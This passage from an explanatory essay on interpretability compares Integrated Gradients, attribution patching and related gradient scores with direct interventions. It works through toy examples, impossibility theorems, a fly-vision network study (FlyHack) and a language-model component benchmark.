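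Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which IG gives a score of 0 to an input that affects the output. The output is the smaller of p and q, the actual values are p = 1 and q = 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, q is always three times p, so p always determines the output. IG therefore gives p a score of 1 and q a score of 0, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. But intervening to set q to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the IG score of 0 can't mean that q doesn't matter.

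They justified the straight line mathematically, claiming that only methods that average gradients along paths satisfy a list of desirable properties, including completeness, and that the straight line is the only single path that treats symmetric inputs alike. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods was false as stated. That claim relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a project, in which greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can go down as well as up, so paths that double back also satisfy the properties.

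The claim holds with one more property, which requires that if a function never decreases as its inputs increase, no input that rises from its baseline gets a negative score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of properties, each of which IG alone satisfies within a class of attribution methods. These results help in choosing between ways of dividing a joint effect, but they don't show that the shares match the effects of single interventions, and the example with p and q shows that the two can differ.

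Other researchers have changed the path for practical reasons. One method avoids regions where gradients fluctuate sharply, because these fluctuations can make the scores noisy. Another starts from a blurred version of the picture instead of a black image and gradually sharpens it.

### Neurons and connections inside a network

IG can also score internal values. A method called conductance moves the input along the usual path and measures how much of the change in the output passes through each neuron. If h is the neuron's activation, then

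conductance of h = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h × dh/dλ dλ.

In the three-number adding network from the first section, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, the hidden unit that holds the full sum has a conductance of 6. The other two units have a conductance of 0 because their output weights are zero. These scores agree with interventions, but they would not always agree in a network with backups, because conductance divides a joint effect the same way ordinary IG does.

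Lundstrom and colleagues propose a related method for images that calculates how much each internal neuron contributes to the IG scores in a highlighted region, such as a bird's head. This identifies candidate neurons for an intervention, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

Researchers can also apply IG to an edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another. What the score measures depends on which of two paths they choose. The first path moves only the signal on that edge from its value on a modified prompt to its value on the original prompt, and holds the receiving component's other inputs fixed. By completeness, the scores for the numbers in the signal then sum to the exact effect of patching the edge. However, this method requires a separate path for every edge, which takes more computation than patching the edges.

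It takes less compute to move the whole input from the modified prompt to the original one and use the same gradients for all the edges. For each edge, the researcher multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the edge's two signals. This can avoid the flat regions where attribution patching gives misleading results. But the gradients come from states where everything else in the network has changed too, so the result only estimates the effect of patching that edge.

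### Causal Integrated Gradients

Ordinary IG treats the inputs as if they could vary independently, but in many datasets some inputs cause others. For example, proteins called transcription factors control how active other genes are. A network might predict a cell's condition from one of those genes without using the transcription factor. IG would then attribute the prediction entirely to the gene, although the transcription factor may have caused the gene's activity.

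*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes the path to account for these relationships. The researcher supplies a causal graph showing which inputs affect which others, and a separate model learns to predict each input from its direct causes. The method then credits each input with its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other inputs. An input with causes of its own keeps direct credit only for the part of its change that those causes don't explain.

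The earlier example, in which the total effect cancels out, shows the difference. Let y = a + b, with b = −a and a = 3, and let the baseline be 0 for both a and b.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IG | 3 | −3 |
| Causal IG | 3 direct − 3 indirect = 0 | 0 |

In that example, Causal IG gives the same total, direct and indirect effects as the interventions. Ordinary IG uses only the formula y = a + b, not the rule that b always follows a.

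Michiels and colleagues first tested causal IG on artificial data, where they could calculate the true effect of each intervention. For inputs with no causes in the graph, its ranking matched the true ranking almost perfectly, and ordinary IG did considerably worse. But the prediction model was linear, and the team gave causal IG the true rules relating the inputs. Causal Shapley values, which were given the same rules, did almost as well but took much longer to compute. The team compared only rankings, so the test doesn't show whether the scores were the right size.

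On real immune cells treated with interferon-β, a signalling protein, causal IG ranked the transcription factors that responded to the treatment higher than ordinary IG did. Ordinary IG was better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between treated and untreated cells. This is expected, because causal IG moves credit from genes to whatever regulates them. Removing or reversing arrows in the causal graph made the results worse, while adding false arrows did little harm.

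Causal IG can give a high score to an input the network never reads, if that input causes another one the network does read. Michiels and colleagues say that their method is therefore true to the data rather than to the model, and is not intended for debugging. An experimenter who overwrites the unread input and reruns the network would correctly find no effect.

### What the scores can't settle

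Two example models each take a single input v, with an actual value of 2 and a baseline of 0. In both models, the output changes linearly from each value shown to the next.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at v = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at v = 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Output at v = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at v = 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| IG score | 1 | 1 |

If both lines continue past 2, raising v slightly above 2 would raise the output of A but not of B. IG gives both models the same score, but the raw gradient correctly shows this difference.

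Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result about using attribution scores to answer a yes-or-no question about a model in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" at random with probability p will be right with probability p when the answer is yes and 1 − p when it is no, and these add up to 1. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total for every model.

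The conditions are:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as IG and the popular Shapley-based method SHAP are. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It must include models that behave differently near the input while still producing the same scores, like A and B. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.
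- The question is about the model's behaviour near the input, and the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often IG misleads people about the networks they train, which may be smoother than the worst cases in the proof. The equality between IG and a single intervention still holds. In both A and B, the score of 1 correctly gives the effect of replacing 2 with 0. Intervening with that replacement value would be equally useless for predicting what happens just above 2.

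IG satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows how little one can infer from those properties. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Later researchers have mostly extended the result instead of disputing it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative only if the models consistent with it form a less complex class than the original class, as measured by how well the class can fit random data. By this standard, even the raw gradient is uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable. It becomes informative if we also know that the model's slopes and curvature are small. In the example above, a tight enough limit on curvature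 would exclude B, because its slope changes abruptly from 2 to −1.

Günther and colleagues analyse raw gradients and SHAP, not IG. Their standard is demanding, since a gradient can rule out many models and still fail it if the remaining class is no less complex. As a practical improvement, they suggest reporting whether an explanation holds throughout a region around the input instead of only at one point.

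Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the properties themselves. They prove that when a model is nearly linear, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity, zero scores for unused inputs and a technical condition must behave almost like a gradient times the distance from the baseline. They propose keeping only linearity and building scores from very simple functions. In one version, an input's score is the model's average output when that input keeps its actual value and the others vary. This score is 1 for each input of the smooth OR and 0.5 for each input of the smooth AND, so it distinguishes the two gates. But an unused input's score is the model's average output, which would make the sprite program's byte u look important.

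Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly. To learn what happens just above v = 2, we can run both models at v = 2.1. The output rises from 1 to 1.05 in A and falls from 1 to 0.9 in B.

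## Experiments that compare gradients with interventions

Small examples show which kinds of dependence each measure can detect. The table below lists the results for the sprite program, the saturating function F and the logic gates.

| Kind of dependence | Single intervention | Raw gradient | Surrogate gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (colour c) | detects | detects | detects | detects |
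| Saturation (F at x = 2) | detects | misses | depends on the substitute | detects |
| Threshold or position (j and x) | detects | misses | detects, but the size is unreliable | misses, unless a smooth substitute removes the jump |
| Redundancy (OR) | misses | misses | misses | detects |
| XOR | detects | detects | detects | misses |
| Unused value (u) | gives 0 | gives 0 | gives 0 | gives 0 |

These entries depend on the replacement values and baselines used earlier. For example, replacing x = 2 with 1.5 would also miss the saturation. The gates have no useful gradient, so their entries come from the smooth forms, whose raw and surrogate gradients are the same.

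A zero in any column is therefore ambiguous. Experiments are needed to find out how often each kind of dependence occurs in real systems, and so how much this ambiguity matters.

### Early tests on Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested attribution scores for neural networks that play Atari games. The scores were shown as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to affect a network most. The researchers turned claims that people had based on these maps into predictions, then tested them by editing the state of the game. In Breakout, for example, saliency maps seemed to show that a network had learned to aim the ball through a tunnel in the wall of bricks. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not follow it consistently. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not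 for confirming them.

Only one of the three kinds of map tested used gradients. The other two were made by blurring or masking parts of the picture, which is a form of occlusion. With either method, a map of which pixels matter doesn't establish that the network recognises a tunnel.

Maier and colleagues' emulators would allow a stricter test, because an experimenter could compare each byte's gradient with the exact effect of overwriting that byte. Their paper doesn't rank attribution methods this way, and its Space Invaders test checked only the directions and signs of the gradients. All the comparisons below use neural networks.

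### Replacing every connection in a model of fly vision

*FlyHack*, from October 2026, is an unusually complete comparison because it tested every connection instead of a sample. It studies flyvis, a network that imitates the motion-detecting part of a fruit fly's brain. The network has 64 types of cell, about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million individual connections. The individual connections form 604 groups, each containing all those from one type of cell to another, and a single number scales the strength of each group. "Connection" here means one of these groups.

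The study used ten trained versions of the network and two tasks. In the first task, stripes move across the field of view, and the output is the network's motion signal in the true direction. In the second, the stripes also swap light and dark as they move, which reverses the signal's direction, and the output is the size of the reversed signal.

For each connection, the study made three kinds of replacement:

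- zero, which removes the connection's signal;
- a held-out mean, which is the signal's average over six other movies, with stripes moving in different directions;
- a counterfactual, which is the signal from the other task's movie, copied frame by frame.

It also tried a fourth replacement as a check, and it ran everything three times because the GPU's results were not perfectly repeatable, for a total of about 145,000 runs. The repeats always identified the same 20 strongest connections. The lowest rank correlation between two repeats was 0.98, where 1 means two lists have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The noise was therefore low enough to identify the strong connections, but not to rank the weakest ones.

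The measured effects differed noticeably between the three replacements. On average, only 6.6 of the 20 strongest connections were the same under all three on the first task, and only 5.3 on the second. A gradient-based score therefore can't closely match all three sets of effects.

The study then scored the connections with edge attribution patching, which applies the first-order estimate to connections, and with 20-step IG. It calculated both scores separately for each kind of replacement. The next table compares the scores with the measured effects, averaged over both tasks. The last two columns give the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen top-20 connection above a randomly chosen connection outside the top 20.

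| Score built for | Replacement made | Rank correlation: IG | Rank correlation: attribution patching | Top 20 above others: IG | Top 20 above others: attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| zero | held-out mean | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| zero | counterfactual | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
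| counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A score that assumes a different replacement from the one used in the intervention still separates the strongest connections from the rest, but its ranking of all the connections is almost unrelated to the true ranking.

### Why matching the replacement matters

The distance in a first-order estimate depends on the replacement. If a connection carries a signal s, zeroing it moves the signal by s, while replacing it with its mean m moves it by only s − m. Here are four invented connections:

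| Connection | Gradient | Signal s | Mean m | Estimate for zero | Estimate for mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| D | 20 | 3 | 2 | 60 | 20 |

Connection A carries a large signal that hardly varies, so zeroing it has a large effect but replacing it with its mean has very little. With mean replacement, B ranks above A, and C's effect changes sign. D ranks first with either replacement because the output is so sensitive to it. This is probably why the mismatched scores in FlyHack still found many of the important connections. Both estimates contain the same gradient, and a very large gradient can outweigh an error in the distance. Estimating the size of an effect accurately also requires the correct distance.

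The mismatched score was also wrong about connections with substantial effects. For connections among the 100 strongest, matching raised attribution patching's correlation from 0.13 to 0.78, so the low correlations do not come only from hundreds of tiny effects whose order is mostly noise.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of effects, but *FlyHack* treats it as a measure of agreement on their size. A score that doubled every effect would still have a perfect rank correlation. The results therefore show that matching improves the ordering, but even the matched scores may have the wrong size.

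Scores with high probabilities in the last two columns still make quite a few errors. A probability of 0.97 means that, on average, 3% of the other 584 connections, or about 18, rank above a top-20 connection. That is nearly enough to fill the top 20. Even the best score in the table put only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

Attribution patching ordered the full list better than IG in every matched comparison, although IG was designed to fix the raw gradient's problem with saturation. A likely reason is that the study's version of IG moves all 604 connections together, so most of its gradients come from networks in which every connection is partly replaced. Each intervention replaces only one connection. Attribution patching takes its gradient from the intact network, which is much closer to a network with one connection replaced.

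### What the gradients missed

Across ten networks and two tasks, the true top-20 lists had 400 entries. With scores matched to the held-out mean, 127 of these entries were outside IG's top 40, and 72 were outside attribution patching's top 40.

Before running the experiment, the study's author predicted that the missed connections would tend to be inhibitory, meaning that they reduce the activity of the cells they reach. That prediction was wrong. Inhibitory connections made up 44% of IG's misses and 50% of attribution patching's, compared with 43% to 46% of the true top-20 lists. The author also predicted that both scores would do badly on the second task, with a probability of at most 0.75 in most of the networks, but the averages were 0.94 to 0.95.

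The prediction about inhibitory connections would have seemed correct under the fourth replacement, which was used only as a check and set each signal to its average on the same movie that the network was watching. With this replacement, inhibitory connections made up 56% of IG's misses and 63% of attribution patching's. But these averages contain information about the movie, so the intervention puts back some of what it is supposed to remove. The study showed this by searching for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's behaviour while every other connection carried its average. It found 16 such sets, but 13 of them had no route from the eye's light-detecting cells to the output, so the information about the movie was coming from the replacement values.

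When researchers use interventions as the standard for judging gradients, a poor choice of replacement value can look like an error in the gradient score.

Knowing the exact effect of each connection on its own isn't enough to identify a set of connections that can do the task. The study kept the connections with the largest true effects, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the network still responded correctly to at least six of eight movies. This typically took 320 of the 604 connections. Ranking connections by IG also took 320, while ranking them by attribution patching typically took all 604. Attribution patching predicted the effect of replacing one connection much better than IG did, but that didn't help when the experimenter replaced hundreds.

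### Ranking components of language models

Researchers who study language models often want to know which components are enough to produce an answer, so they test rankings of components by replacing many at once. *Matryoshka attribution*, from September 2026, compares methods on a benchmark that does this. It covers 12 model-task combinations across four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The components are the attention heads, the MLP layers and the input, for a total of 157 in GPT-2 small and about a thousand in Llama.

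For each ranking, the benchmark keeps the top k components and replaces all the others with their activations from a modified prompt. Let D(k) be the correct answer's lead in logits over the answer to the modified prompt. The share of the original lead that survives is

faithfulness(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0)).

The benchmark's score is the area under this curve as k rises from 0.1% to 100% of the components. A random order scores about 0.25, because faithfulness stays near 0 until half the components are in place and then rises to 1. Scores can exceed 1, because replacing components that oppose the answer can make the lead larger than the original.

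The team's method, MAttr, averaged 2.06 on the test examples. The other scores below follow from the average gaps the team reports between MAttr and each method.

| Method | Average score | Passes through the model per task |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | none |
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | 100 to 1,000 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 500 to 5,000 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.29 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| IG, 30 steps | 1.28 | 3,000 to 30,000 |
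| Single interventions, denoising | 0.28 | 63,000 to 144,000 |
| Single interventions, noising | 1.14 | 63,000 to 144,000 |
| MAttr | 2.06 | 500 |

The passes are forward passes for the interventions and backward passes for the other methods.

Input times gradient, the first-order estimate, did little better than a random order. On the task of choosing a name, it scored the same as a random order in three of the four models. Integrated Gradients needed more than five steps. On the same task in the Qwen model, it scored 0.25 with five steps and 1.37 with ten. Using thirty steps instead of ten made no difference on average.

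IG therefore beat the first-order estimate here, whereas in FlyHack the first-order estimate was better at ordering single effects. These results are compatible because IG partly replaces every component along its path, which resembles a test that replaces most of the network, while the first-order estimate describes small changes to an intact network. A score should match the intervention in both how many values are replaced and what replaces them.

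Noising one component at a time, which measures single effects exactly, scored slightly lower than IG with ten steps, though it took many times as many passes. The benchmark tests the effect of replacing everything outside the top k at once, and the effects of single replacements don't add up to that. IG's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it measures single effects better than an intervention does.

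IG's advantage over noising also came entirely from one task, choosing a name. On the validation examples, IG averaged 1.51 on that task and noising averaged 0.97. On the other tasks noising was slightly ahead, with 1.25 against 1.20 for IG. The reason for this difference is uncertain. Backup heads could explain it, because they hide the effects of single interventions on the name task, but the two methods tied on GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers have studied those heads most closely.

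Denoising did no better than a random order. If most of these tasks need several components to work together, like the inputs to an AND gate, restoring one at a time will rarely help.

The benchmark also tests the concern that RelP misses a component's effect on where the model attends. On the name task in GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25, the same as a random order. Letting gradients flow through the attention weights again raised the score to 1.41. The change also helped on Gemma but made the score much worse on Llama, and the average over all 12 combinations rose only from 0.72 to 0.85. RelP's near-perfect correlation with patching in GPT-2 Large was for MLP layers, so it didn't guarantee a good ranking when attention heads were included.

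MAttr learns its ranking by training on joint replacements. At each step it picks a random k, partly replaces the components outside the current top k, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The benchmark tests almost the same thing that MAttr is trained to do, so its high score is less surprising. After one step of a simple form of training, its expected scores are provably a weighted version of IG, with the average score subtracted. Further training improves the ranking well beyond IG's. On a second measure, which rewards small sets of components that keep the correct answer ahead, IG was much closer to MAttr and sometimes slightly better.

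### Why smooth networks can agree where a program does not

The closest agreement between gradients and interventions comes from a simpler setting. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained small transformers to forecast simulated systems with known causal rules. Most systems had 10 to 50 variables, each depending on a few earlier values of the others. The researchers shifted each input by one standard deviation, measured the average effect on the forecast, and compared it with a gradient-based score.

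The shifts and the scores were strongly correlated in both a linear and a nonlinear system, more so in the linear one. The text gives no correlation coefficient, so the result is hard to compare with FlyHack's. The score multiplied each input by a gradient with altered backward rules, similar to those in RelP, and averaged the absolute values over many examples, so it wasn't a raw gradient.

A mathematical result that Wang and colleagues use in their main proof shows why a gradient can be informative here and useless in the sprite program. For a sufficiently smooth function f of one value, the change in the output between two points is the sum of the slopes between them:

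f(b) − f(a) = ∫ f′(v) dv, from v = a to v = b.

If the slope is zero everywhere, the right-hand side is zero, so the output can't depend on the value. The equation also holds for networks with corners, but it fails for the sprite program, where pixel 3 jumps when the sprite reaches it. A researcher could average raw gradients over a million starting states and still find no sign that x or j affects the screen.

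Averaging over examples helps with saturation and redundancy, because some examples may fall where F is still rising, or where the other input of the OR gate is off. A value that looks unused in one run can therefore get a high average score. But the average doesn't measure the value's effect in a particular run, so researchers who study a single answer from a language model can't use it to get around these problems.

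The size of the change also matters. A shift of one standard deviation is moderate compared with the input's normal variation, and a linear system responds to it exactly as the gradient predicts. Overwriting a byte with 0 or swapping one name for another can be a much larger change. Attention weights are smooth functions, but when one is saturated, its gradient can still badly underestimate the effect of a large change. Smoothness ensures that the gradient is nonzero somewhere between the two values, but not necessarily at the value in the actual run.

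Agreement between gradients and interventions on a network is also no evidence that the network models the world correctly. When the simulated systems contained hidden variables, the transformers learned false links between the visible ones. If a transformer learned a false link from one variable to another, shifting the first in its input would change its forecast of the second, and the gradient would be large, but changing the first variable in the simulated system would have no effect on the second.

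### What each method costs

For one network, task and kind of replacement, *FlyHack* needed 604 runs to measure every effect once, compared with 20 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients and one for attribution patching.

This saving matters only when running every intervention would take too much compute. One GPU can run a small sweep of the Atari's memory in almost no time, so estimating the results with gradients would gain nothing and miss every value that acts through a position or a branch. Even the 604 connections in flyvis were few enough to test exhaustively. Gradients become necessary for large language models, which have billions of activations.

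### Screening by gradient and confirming by intervention

A common compromise, which Kramár and colleagues use, is to score every value with a gradient-based method, then intervene on the values with the highest scores. If the gradient-based method overestimates a value's effect, the intervention on that value wastes a run but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

In FlyHack, an experimenter could test only the 40 connections with the highest scores, which would take 40 runs instead of 604. On average, those 40 would include 82% of the true top 20 if the scores came from attribution patching and 68% if they came from IG, compared with about 7% for a random choice of 40. The runs would also measure the effect of each of the 40 connections and show which ones the score had overestimated.

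The remaining 18% are harder to deal with because the results would not show that they were missing. If the screen had missed four of the top 20, testing 40 of the other 564 connections at random would find at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. Replacing the untested connections in groups, as Kramár and colleagues do with activations, would cover more of them per run, but opposite effects within a group can cancel.

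The screen should also suit the intervention that follows. The FlyHack results support using attribution patching with the mean built into the score for single replacements with a mean, and the benchmark supports using IG with at least ten steps for finding a set of components that can work without the rest of the network. Using both would reduce the chance of missing a value completely, because they fail in different cases, as the OR and XOR gates show.

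Redundancy causes a further problem at the confirmation stage. Both inputs of an OR gate would pass a screen that used IG, but the experimenter would then replace each one separately, find no effect, and discard both as false alarms. To avoid this, the experimenter can take the candidates that scored high but had no effect when replaced alone, and retest them by replacing them together.
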